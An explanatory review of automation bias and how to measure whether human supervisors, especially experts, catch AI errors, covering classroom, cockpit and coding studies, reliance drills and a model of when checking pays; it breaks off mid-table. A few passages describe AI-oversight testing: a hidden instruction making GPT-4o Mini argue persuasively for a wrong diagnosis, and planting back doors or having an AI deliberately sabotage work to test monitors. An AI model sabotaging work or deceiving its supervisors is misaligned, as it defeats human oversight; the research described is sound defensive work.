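# Human Overreliance on AI Assistants, and Supervision by People Who Can Already Do the Task

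## Overreliance, automation bias and the job of supervising an AI

Overreliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. It can happen wherever an organisation has a person check an AI system's work before it is used, as when a radiologist signs off a machine-written report or a programmer reviews generated code. Psychologists studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their research.

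In a trial at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025, 17 expert tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching. Some pupils aged 13 to 15 who got a maths question wrong on the Eedi learning platform entered a chat with LearnLM. A tutor read each of LearnLM's drafts before the pupil saw it, and could approve it, edit it or write a replacement. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that the tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Tutors most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. After the trial, the tutors reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

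Each of these tutors was a supervisor, meaning a person responsible for checking an AI system's output and able to accept, change or reject it. The 74.4% approval rate alone doesn't show whether they supervised well, because approving nearly all the drafts would have been correct if nearly all were sound. The five errors don't show this either, because they came only from drafts that tutors had changed. Any wrong draft that a tutor approved unchanged would not have been counted, so five in 3,617 is best read as a minimum.

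### The terms

A tutor who sends a pupil an AI-written draft stating that three eighths of 64 is 32, when it is 24, has overrelied on the model. Underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right, as when a tutor throws out a correct explanation because the method looks unfamiliar. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and older papers use those words. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both from outside the laboratory. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

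Overreliance and underreliance describe what a person did with an output. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment, and is one possible cause of overreliance. A tutor who gets 24, sees 32 in the model's draft and concludes that the model must be right is showing automation bias, as is a tutor who never does the sum because the draft already contains an answer.

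The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as sending the pupil the wrong number. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the first line of the pupil's working has a sign error, and the draft responds only to the last line. A tutor who reads the draft and skips the working will miss the sign error, though the draft contains no false statement.

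Complacency, which means checking a machine less than its actual error rate warrants, is harder to identify. A tutor who reads the first hundred drafts closely, finds nothing wrong and then starts to skim may be complacent or sensible, depending on how often the drafts are wrong and how much harm an error does. If a model errs once in 700 messages and each error causes a minute of confusion, skimming could be a fair use of the tutor's time, but it would not be for a system that recommends drug doses with the same error rate.

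### Before, during or after

How much a supervisor can prevent depends on when they check the AI's output. The Eedi tutors approved each message before it was sent, so they could stop any error from reaching the pupil. This requires a human decision for every message, and the protection depends on how carefully the tutor reads each one before approving it.

An autopilot, a chemical plant or an AI agent working on a computer acts by itself, and its supervisor watches and steps in if something looks wrong. By then some of the damage may already be done, so the supervisor can prevent only the rest. The system also keeps running when the supervisor stops paying attention, whereas a pupil whose tutor wanders off waits for a reply.

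A supervisor who reviews logs afterwards can't prevent the logged error, but can correct the record, make amends to whoever was harmed, and change the system so that the error does not recur. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks in order to retrain or redesign it, as when a designer watches for drift in a model's accuracy. Unfair treatment of one group may show up only across many decisions, so systemic oversight can catch it where a supervisor who sees decisions one at a time could not.

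Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A person who answers for every action of a system but sees only its logs is in that position, and arguably a person who must approve drafts faster than anyone could read them is too.

### Bainbridge and the cockpit studies

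Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) makes the classic argument that such jobs go wrong, drawing on process plants and some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are largely abnormal situations that are rare and hard. Meanwhile, the operator loses the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor an automated process lose manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and when the readings swing, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators' knowledge also fades, since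 people retrieve quickly only what they use often. The third loss is their sense of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

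Bainbridge also argued that monitoring is itself hard to do well. She cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The assignment is odd, too, because the plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge whether it was doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

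This was an argument supported by earlier studies, and only parts of it carry over to a tutor approving drafts. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display does not apply directly, because the tutor has a steady stream of text to read. The point about logs may well apply, since a tutor can click "approve" without reading as easily as someone can copy down a number without noticing it. Much of the argument also concerns people who have lost their skill, whereas expert tutors in a two-month trial presumably still had theirs.

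In the 1990s, a group around Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago named the problem "automation bias". The term is already in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In their best-known study, *Automation Bias*, pilots who were used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or reported one wrongly. The paper describes the bias as a shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cues instead of looking at the other information and thinking it through. Pilots who felt accountable for how they handled the automation double-checked it more.

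Those flights could not show whether the automation caused people to miss events or whether they would have missed them anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that could distinguish the two. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six more it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

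Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group, so the aid was worth having despite the errors it caused. The aided students also underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time, so an inflated opinion of the aid can't explain why they relied on it too heavily. However, the participants were undergraduates with little at stake, and the joystick task took up most of their attention.

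Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

### Why AI safety depends on it

Developers use human judgments to train and evaluate language models. A rater who prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one pushes the model towards fluent wrong answers, and the same mistake in an evaluation makes the model look better than it is. After release, users are often the last people who can catch the errors that training failed to fix. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, blames automation bias for harms ranging from false legal accusations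 to deaths.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. They also relay a longer-term concern, which they call highly speculative, that people whose decision-making has weakened may become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors.

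Legislators have nonetheless relied on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the law calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, the use of AI to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

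None of this binds anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Future of Privacy Forum). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

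The awareness requirement looks like the weakest part. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and if anything overestimated how often, yet they followed its wrong instructions about two times in three. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make the related legal criticism that the Act concentrates on what providers must do and does not adequately address system design and context of use as causes of the bias. The power to override is a stronger provision, but it helps only a supervisor who has noticed something to override.

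### The puzzle

The Eedi tutors could have written every reply they approved. Such people should make the best supervisors, since they can work out the right answer and compare it with the AI's. A supervisor who cannot do the task has to judge a reply by its tone and plausibility, but a language model sounds plausible whether or not it is right.

To catch an error, a supervisor has to read closely enough to see it, recognise it as an error, and then act on the doubt. Skill helps with recognition, but it could make a supervisor read either more or less closely. Checking takes an expert less effort, which is a reason to do more of it, but an expert may also assume that any real mistake would be obvious, and skim. Distraction makes skimming more tempting, and 14 of the 17 Eedi tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. As for acting on a doubt,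 the students in Skitka's experiment often followed the aid even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

Experts show automation bias too, so expertise does not make people immune, but experts might still miss far fewer errors than novices do. Expertise in a field also does not guarantee that a person would have got a particular item right. To find out whether competence protects a supervisor, a researcher has to know how that person does on the same task without the AI, and then see how they do when the AI gets it wrong.

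## Study designs and measures

A person who accepts a wrong output has overrelied on the AI in that instance, but may still have been right to trust it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the cases by the kind of error the AI makes. If its errors are random and look like its correct answers, nobody can pick them out. The person should then follow the AI on every item if it is more accurate than they are, and on none if it is less accurate. Following it will let some errors through, but more care would not have caught them. If the errors follow a pattern that a person could spot, as when a maths model mishandles negative numbers, the person should judge case by case. To show that someone trusts an AI too much, a researcher needs evidence that they accepted errors they could have caught, and that catching them was worth the effort.

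Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants' self-rated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice. People's confidence is also a poor guide to how well they have checked an AI's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers check an AI agent's code. In 34 of the 43 cases where a programmer handed over code with a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a new display for reviewing an agent's work that made users faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

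### Four outcomes and three rates

Measurement starts from two facts about each output: whether the AI was right, and whether the supervisor accepted it.

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects or corrects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor rejects or corrects, so it uses only the bottom row. The keep rate is the share of right outputs that the supervisor accepts, so it uses only the top row. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the supervisor accepts, which combines both rows.

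Suppose two supervisors each check the same 200 outputs, of which 40 are wrong.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 40) | 24 | 6 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 160) | 8 | 26 |
| Outputs approved (of 200) | 168 | 168 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 84% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 15% |
| Keep rate | 95% | 83.75% |

A manager who tracks approvals would see no difference between A and B. But B rejects wrong outputs slightly less often than right ones, and would have done about as well by rejecting 32 outputs at random. Before B's review, 20% of the outputs were wrong. Of the 168 that B approved, 34 are wrong, which is still 20%. Of those that A approved, under 10% are wrong.

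The catch rate isn't enough either, since a supervisor who rejects everything scores 100%. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) treat checking as a problem in signal detection, the psychology of telling signal from noise. Their sensitivity measure, d′, converts the catch rate and the rate of needless rejections into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. A supervisor who can't tell correct answers from errors scores zero, however suspicious they are. Supervisor A scores about 1.9 and supervisor B about zero. The workplace test that Peh and colleagues are developing mixes true but surprising statements with the errors, so that candidates gain nothing by doubting everything.

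Signal detection theory can also be used to set how much evidence of error a supervisor should require before rejecting an output. The threshold is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of a missed error. If one output in five is wrong and the two harms are equal, the threshold is four. The supervisor should then reject an output only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If one output in 700 is wrong, the threshold is about 700 with equal harms, or about seven if a missed error is a hundred times as harmful as a needless rejection. A supervisor can therefore have a low catch rate without being complacent.

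### Recording an answer before the advice

The four outcomes leave out what the supervisor would have done alone. A tutor whom the AI talks out of a correct answer lands in the same box as a tutor who would have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer and colleagues separate these cases by having each person answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They set aside the items on which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whom the person is relying on when both give the same answer. The remaining items yield two measures:

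- **Relative AI reliance**: of the items where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, the share on which the person's final answer was right.
- **Relative self-reliance**: of the items where the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the share on which the person's final answer was still right.

For a competent supervisor, relative self-reliance measures most of the risk. Suppose a supervisor reviewing the same 200 outputs would answer 95% of the items correctly alone, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The AI could correct this person on only eight items but could mislead them on 38. If their relative self-reliance is 60%, they abandon about 15 right answers. Even if they accept all eight corrections, they end up with about 183 right answers, compared with 190 alone. For a supervisor who is right 55% of the time, the AI could help on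 72 items and mislead on 22, so their result depends much more on relative AI reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who saw the AI's advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means they kept 70.4% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and 71.9% of their right first answers when the AI was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong, so the paper seems too generous in taking these results as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Their unaided accuracy was about 55% on a two-way choice, so many of the right answers they kept were probably lucky guesses. The group that also saw which words had influenced the AI's advice kept 61.1% of wrong first answers and 69.5% of right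 ones, which is weak evidence that they could sometimes tell right advice from wrong.

Reporting both measures matters because a change in the interface can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people generally follow the AI somewhat more often, which raises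 the combined score whenever the AI is usually right.

### Comparing the designs

Researchers collect these numbers in six main ways. The methods differ in whether the researcher knows that an output was wrong, whether the researcher knows what the supervisor would have done alone, and whether the setting resembles real work.

| Design | Known errors? | Unaided performance known? | Real working conditions? |
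| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Yes | Only with a separate test | Usually not |
| Answer first, then advice | Yes, if the task has an answer key | Yes, for each item | No |
| Random access to the AI | Yes, if the task has an answer key | Yes, as a group average | Sometimes |
| Random AI preference | No answer is wrong | Only with a first choice or a group without AI | Sometimes |
| Audit of logs | Only after experts re-check outputs | No | Yes |
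| Natural experiment | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |

In a planted-error study, the researcher inserts a wrong output and sees whether the supervisor notices. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each programmer six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible check in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, a catch rate of 39%. The researcher knows where the errors are in this design, so can count exactly how many were caught. But the result depends heavily on which errors the researcher chose. Programmers fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. The 39% figure is therefore specific to this combination of programmers and defects, and shouldn't be quoted as the rate for programmers in general.

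In the **answer-first design**, participants answer each item themselves before they see the AI's advice. Only this design gives both an unaided and an aided answer from the same person on the same item. It has become the standard method. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used it. But people who have just worked out an answer are better placed to check the AI's than people who see the AI's answer first, as most supervisors at work do. The review lists "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before or while they get help, among the methods that improved reliance. The design may therefore reduce some of the overreliance it is meant to measure. It could also make people reluctant to change an answer they have committed to.

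**Random access to the AI.** Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, as in Skitka's experiment with students. They can also vary the quality of the AI. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) discusses an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with a better AI, a worse one or none. Random assignment shows how the AI affects people on average, including in ways nobody thought to look for. It can't show whether a particular recruiter would have got a particular application right without the AI. A better average can also hide new errors. Skitka's students did better overall with the aid, but they followed most of its wrong instructions.

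**Random AI preference.** When a decision has no correct answer, such as which of two good essays is better, researchers can still randomize which option the AI recommends. If 70% of people choose the first essay when the AI recommends it, and 50% do when the AI recommends the second, the recommendation has shifted the choice by 20 percentage points. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) varied the content of advice in a similar way. Participants divided a pension among eleven products, saw a recommendation from either GPT-4 Turbo, which favoured riskier products, or GPT-4o, which was more cautious, and could then revise their choice. The design measures influence, and it also works with supervisors who can make the choice themselves. It can't measure overreliance as defined here, because no output is wrong. Following the AI could even be sensible if its preference carries information that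 the person lacks.

**Audits of logs.** Records of real work show how supervisors handled real outputs at the natural error rate, without deceiving anyone. To calculate a catch rate from them, an auditor has to identify the errors in a random sample of approved outputs as well as rejected ones. The audit in the LearnLM trial covered only messages that tutors had changed, so it could not produce a catch rate. An auditor who re-checked 50 of the outputs that supervisor A approved would expect to find about five errors, compared with about ten for supervisor B. Rare errors require far larger samples. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 approved outputs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 5% of approved outputs are wrong.

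Logs are also weak evidence of attention. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded every keystroke and cursor movement, and the amount a programmer typed or moved the cursor did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. But programmers spent a larger share of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that scores its reviewers on visible activity could therefore reward the wrong people. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation's record of a human review may be little evidence that anyone could have detected or stopped a harmful decision.

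A **natural experiment** occasionally arises when a software fault or rule change accidentally exposes some supervisors to wrong advice. For example, a child-welfare agency's screening tool displayed miscalculated risk scores to its staff. Supervisors in these situations have no reason to suspect a test, and their decisions have real consequences. To draw a causal conclusion, researchers have to argue that the errors affected cases regardless of their difficulty and that nothing else changed at the same time. They also can't choose how large or obvious the errors are, or repeat the event to check their findings.

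### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose reliance drills in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a drill, an organisation secretly inserts mistakes into the AI output that its staff use, much as many companies send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. Staff pass if they reject the mistakes and may be overreliant if they accept them.

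The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to insert, which should be subtle but serious enough to matter. It then weighs realism against risk, because an unannounced drill during normal work reveals the most about behaviour but also has the most potential for harm. Afterwards, it checks for harm and corrects any that occurred. Someone who misses an error first gets a simple warning, then training if they keep missing errors. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the decision process or withdraw the AI.

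Hunter and colleagues consider doctors who use an AI to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the AI would introduce a small but important medical inaccuracy. If the doctor tried to send that email, the system would block it, flag the doctor as possibly overreliant and tell them about the mistake. Doctors could suspend these drills when a patient needed an urgent reply.

Getting a model to make the mistakes on purpose can be difficult. Hunter and colleagues used a hidden instruction to make GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, argue convincingly for the wrong heart condition in an exam question. When Peh and colleagues tried something similar with a current commercial model in October 2026, it refused all five times, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planted error. They now use ordinary code to insert errors after the model has replied.

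Drills raise an ethical problem because they deceive people at work and may put third parties at risk if a safeguard fails. In settings such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in training exercises, never on live systems. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, switch to unmonitored AI tools to escape the drills, or start rejecting good advice. They recommend debriefing people afterwards. An organisation that runs drills should also track the keep rate, because counting only missed errors would not show whether staff have started rejecting good advice.

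Drills at the suggested rate can measure a large department reasonably well, but they are too infrequent to judge one doctor reliably. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails each working day would face about one drill a month. If that doctor caught nine out of twelve in a year, the measured catch rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Failing a drill does not prove overreliance in this sense either, because a medical student who misses a planted error may not know the answer. The doctors' email example avoids this problem by assuming that doctors already know the medicine, which is plausible for routine enquiries but less so for unusual ones.

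Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of their proposal but do not report running one. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two altered answers followed by feedback. The researchers would then count the questions that more students got right alone than with the AI, and check whether the altered answers and feedback had reduced that number.

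The closest available evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' study, in which programmers saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Feedback may have made them more careful, but every participant received it, so practice could explain the improvement equally well. Another result suggests that any alertness may be brief. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, a monthly drill would measure vigilance but do little to maintain it.

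For AI companies whose agents do research and write code, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and reporting the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing only the human reviewers would miss most of the ways an error could get through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a related test in which an AI deliberately tries to sabotage work inside a sealed copy of the company's systems. It cautions that such experiments measure what an oversight system can do, which is not quite the same as what it does in daily use.

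### What can distort the results

People in an experiment about checking AI usually suspect that the AI will make mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues explicitly told their programmers that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. The programmers still missed 61% of the silent defects, which is more worrying than the same result without a warning, because a warning should raise the catch rate. For the same reason, a high catch rate in a study with such a warning would be weaker evidence about ordinary work.

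AI error rates are usually far higher in experiments than in practice. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those they showed. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 50%, below the 55% that people managed alone. The paper calls people's reluctance to follow correct advice "severe" under-reliance, but ignoring this AI would have been a reasonable policy. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites vigilance research showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer. Catch rates from studies with many errors therefore probably overstate the share of errors people would catch in work where errors are rare. Researchers still have a good reason to use high error rates, because if one output in 700 is wrong, a supervisor has to check about 28,000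 outputs to encounter 40 errors.

Long series of tasks may distort results in the other direction. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify the occupations in 50 short biographies, with one wrong AI prediction in every five. In three of the four conditions, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five, while people spent less and less time on each biography. Splitting the work into ten short sessions did not produce the expected improvement, but participants complained about the number of sessions, so the split may not have made the work less tiring. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people were bored, which would make the result partly an artefact of long experiments, or had come to trust the AI more, which would be a problem in any workplace.

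Low stakes give people little reason to check an AI's advice. Schemmer's participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Skimming may be sensible for someone paid a few cents to classify hotel reviews, but that doesn't mean a radiologist would skim a scan. Professionals have more to lose from a mistake, but they also have deadlines and other patients, and studies of lay participants can't show how professionals balance these pressures.

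A catch rate is harder to interpret when the AI makes its mistakes on items that people also find hard. Supervisor A, who caught 24 of 40 errors, may be right on 95% of all items when working alone but on only 60% of the items the AI gets wrong. A would then have got 24 of those 40 right without the AI, and its wrong advice may never have replaced a correct answer. If A would have got 38 right, the same catch rate means that the AI's advice led A to get about 14 more items wrong. Choosing at random which items receive altered advice removes the link between error and difficulty. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) did this by switching the recommendation on two randomly selected tasks. However, such errors may fall on easy items, where supervisors catch them more readily than the AI's natural mistakes.

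The lack of an unaided baseline limits even well-designed studies of planted errors. Among Dissanayake's programmers, self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediates 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. This is weak evidence that competence protects a supervisor from overreliance, because only six people called themselves beginners and seven advanced, and nobody measured whether each could have written correct code for the same tasks alone. The advanced programmers may have left as large a share of their ability unused as the beginners did.

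A baseline goes out of date if people lose skill while they work with the AI. If a supervisor's catch rate and unaided accuracy both fell, a researcher using the old baseline would mistake the loss of skill for growing deference to the AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest repeating "AI-off" tests to track unaided performance over time. They have tried this only in simulation.

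## Theory of when a supervisor stops checking

Checking takes time, and most of the outputs a supervisor checks will turn out to be right. Weighing the time a check takes against the errors it would prevent gives a standard for how much a sensible person would check, and for how that should change as the AI improves or the supervisor becomes more skilled. Real people don't make this calculation, but without such a standard, nobody can judge whether a supervisor who skims is being careless or making reasonable use of limited time.

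### A rule for checking

Suppose a supervisor can either approve an output unread or check it first. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from a missed error, and *m* the cost of checking, in the same units as the loss. A check prevents a loss only when the output is wrong and the supervisor finds the error, so the supervisor should check when

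(1 − a) × d × L > m.

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors (d = 0.9), an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 (L = 100), and a check takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5 (m = 5). If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 18, so it is worth the effort. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only 2.7, so the supervisor should approve the output unread. Checking stops being worthwhile when accuracy rises above about 94.4%. A supervisor who follows this rule will catch 90% of the weaker AI's errors and none of the better one's, despite being equally able and conscientious in both jobs.

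Distraction affects both sides of the inequality. When a supervisor has a second task, each check sets back that task, which raises m. They also read less attentively and find fewer errors, which lowers d. If m rises to 12 and d falls to 0.6, checking stops being worthwhile once accuracy reaches 80%.

The rule overstates the benefit of checking in one respect, because it ignores right answers that the supervisor spoils. Suppose a supervisor who checks also replaces 3% of right outputs with wrong ones, at a loss of 100 each. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, checking then prevents an average loss of 2.7 per output and causes one of 2.9, so it would do slightly more harm than good even if it took no time or effort.

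*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a similar rule for a person who must either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. The person accepts if the AI's accuracy is at least their own minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is the effort of solving the problem, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Deferring to a less accurate AI can therefore be rational for that person. For example, if γ + β is 100 and λ is 15, someone who is right 90% of the time should accept the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, because their own answer would be worth only 10 more on average, which is less than the effort of 15.

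The two rules give different results when the AI is more accurate than its supervisor. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, the supervisor then always accepts the AI's answer, since their own would be worse. But a checker who is less accurate overall can still help by recognising some of the AI's mistakes. For example, a tutor who gets 80% of a set of problems right could improve on an AI that gets 90% right if they can tell when it has misread the question.

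### Why a competent supervisor might check less

Skill makes a check easier and more likely to find an error. An expert who finds 95% of errors with 2 units of effort per check should keep checking until the AI's accuracy reaches 97.9%. A novice who finds 40% with 8 units of effort per check should stop when it reaches 80%. So with the same AI and the same stakes, the expert should check more outputs than the novice.

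If skilled supervisors turn out to check less, something else must be at work. The candidates that follow are hypotheses.

One reason experts may stop checking carefully is that they overestimate how obvious an error would be. Suppose an expert believes that a skim catches 80% of errors and a careful reading 95%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, careful reading seems to catch only 3 more errors per 100 outputs, which may not be worth the trouble. If a skim actually catches 30%, careful reading would catch 13 more. The expert has misjudged their own skimming, not the AI. An expert whose skim does catch 80% is right to skim, and an observer who judged them by time spent checking would misjudge them.

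Overconfidence doesn't always lead to overreliance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overrated the precision of their own information. The same participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which fits the checking rule if confident predictions are more often right. The hypothesis about experts requires a narrower belief, that they will easily notice the AI's errors.

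Experts may also stop checking because their time is worth more on other work. Suppose an expert checks an output in one minute and a novice takes three, but a minute is worth 6 for the expert and 1 for the novice. Each check then takes time worth 6 from the expert and 3 from the novice. If the AI is 95% accurate and a missed error loses 100, an expert who finds 95% of errors prevents an average loss of 4.75 per check and should stop, while a novice who finds 70% prevents 3.5 and should continue. The expert has a good reason to check less, provided that the other work really is worth that much.

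A supervisor may also stop checking because the answer looks right. An AI's solution often uses the method and layout that an expert would have used, and the expert may take the resemblance as confirmation. A novice might have to work through every line because all of them are unfamiliar. An expert's agreement with the AI is also weaker evidence than it seems if both rely on the same clues, since they will then tend to make the same mistakes. Moehring has found that radiologists failed to allow for this overlap when they used an AI's predictions, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion at the business school.

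An experiment could separate these explanations. Showing experts the errors they missed should help if they were overconfident about skimming, but make little difference if they were short of time. A lighter workload should help mainly in the second case. If familiarity is the problem, experts should catch more errors when the AI presents the same answer in an unusual form.

### Joint accuracy

A supervisor can catch more errors than a colleague and still lose more from having the AI. To see how, let *k* be the keep rate and *c* the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor corrects. The joint accuracy of supervisor and AI is

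J = a × k + (1 − a) × c.

The share corrected can be lower than the catch rate, because a tutor may reject a bad explanation and write another bad one. The formula also counts every rejected right output as a wrong final answer, which can overstate errors a little, since the tutor's replacement may also be right.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and two supervisors each keep 97% of its right outputs.

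| | Stronger supervisor | Weaker supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40% | 10% |
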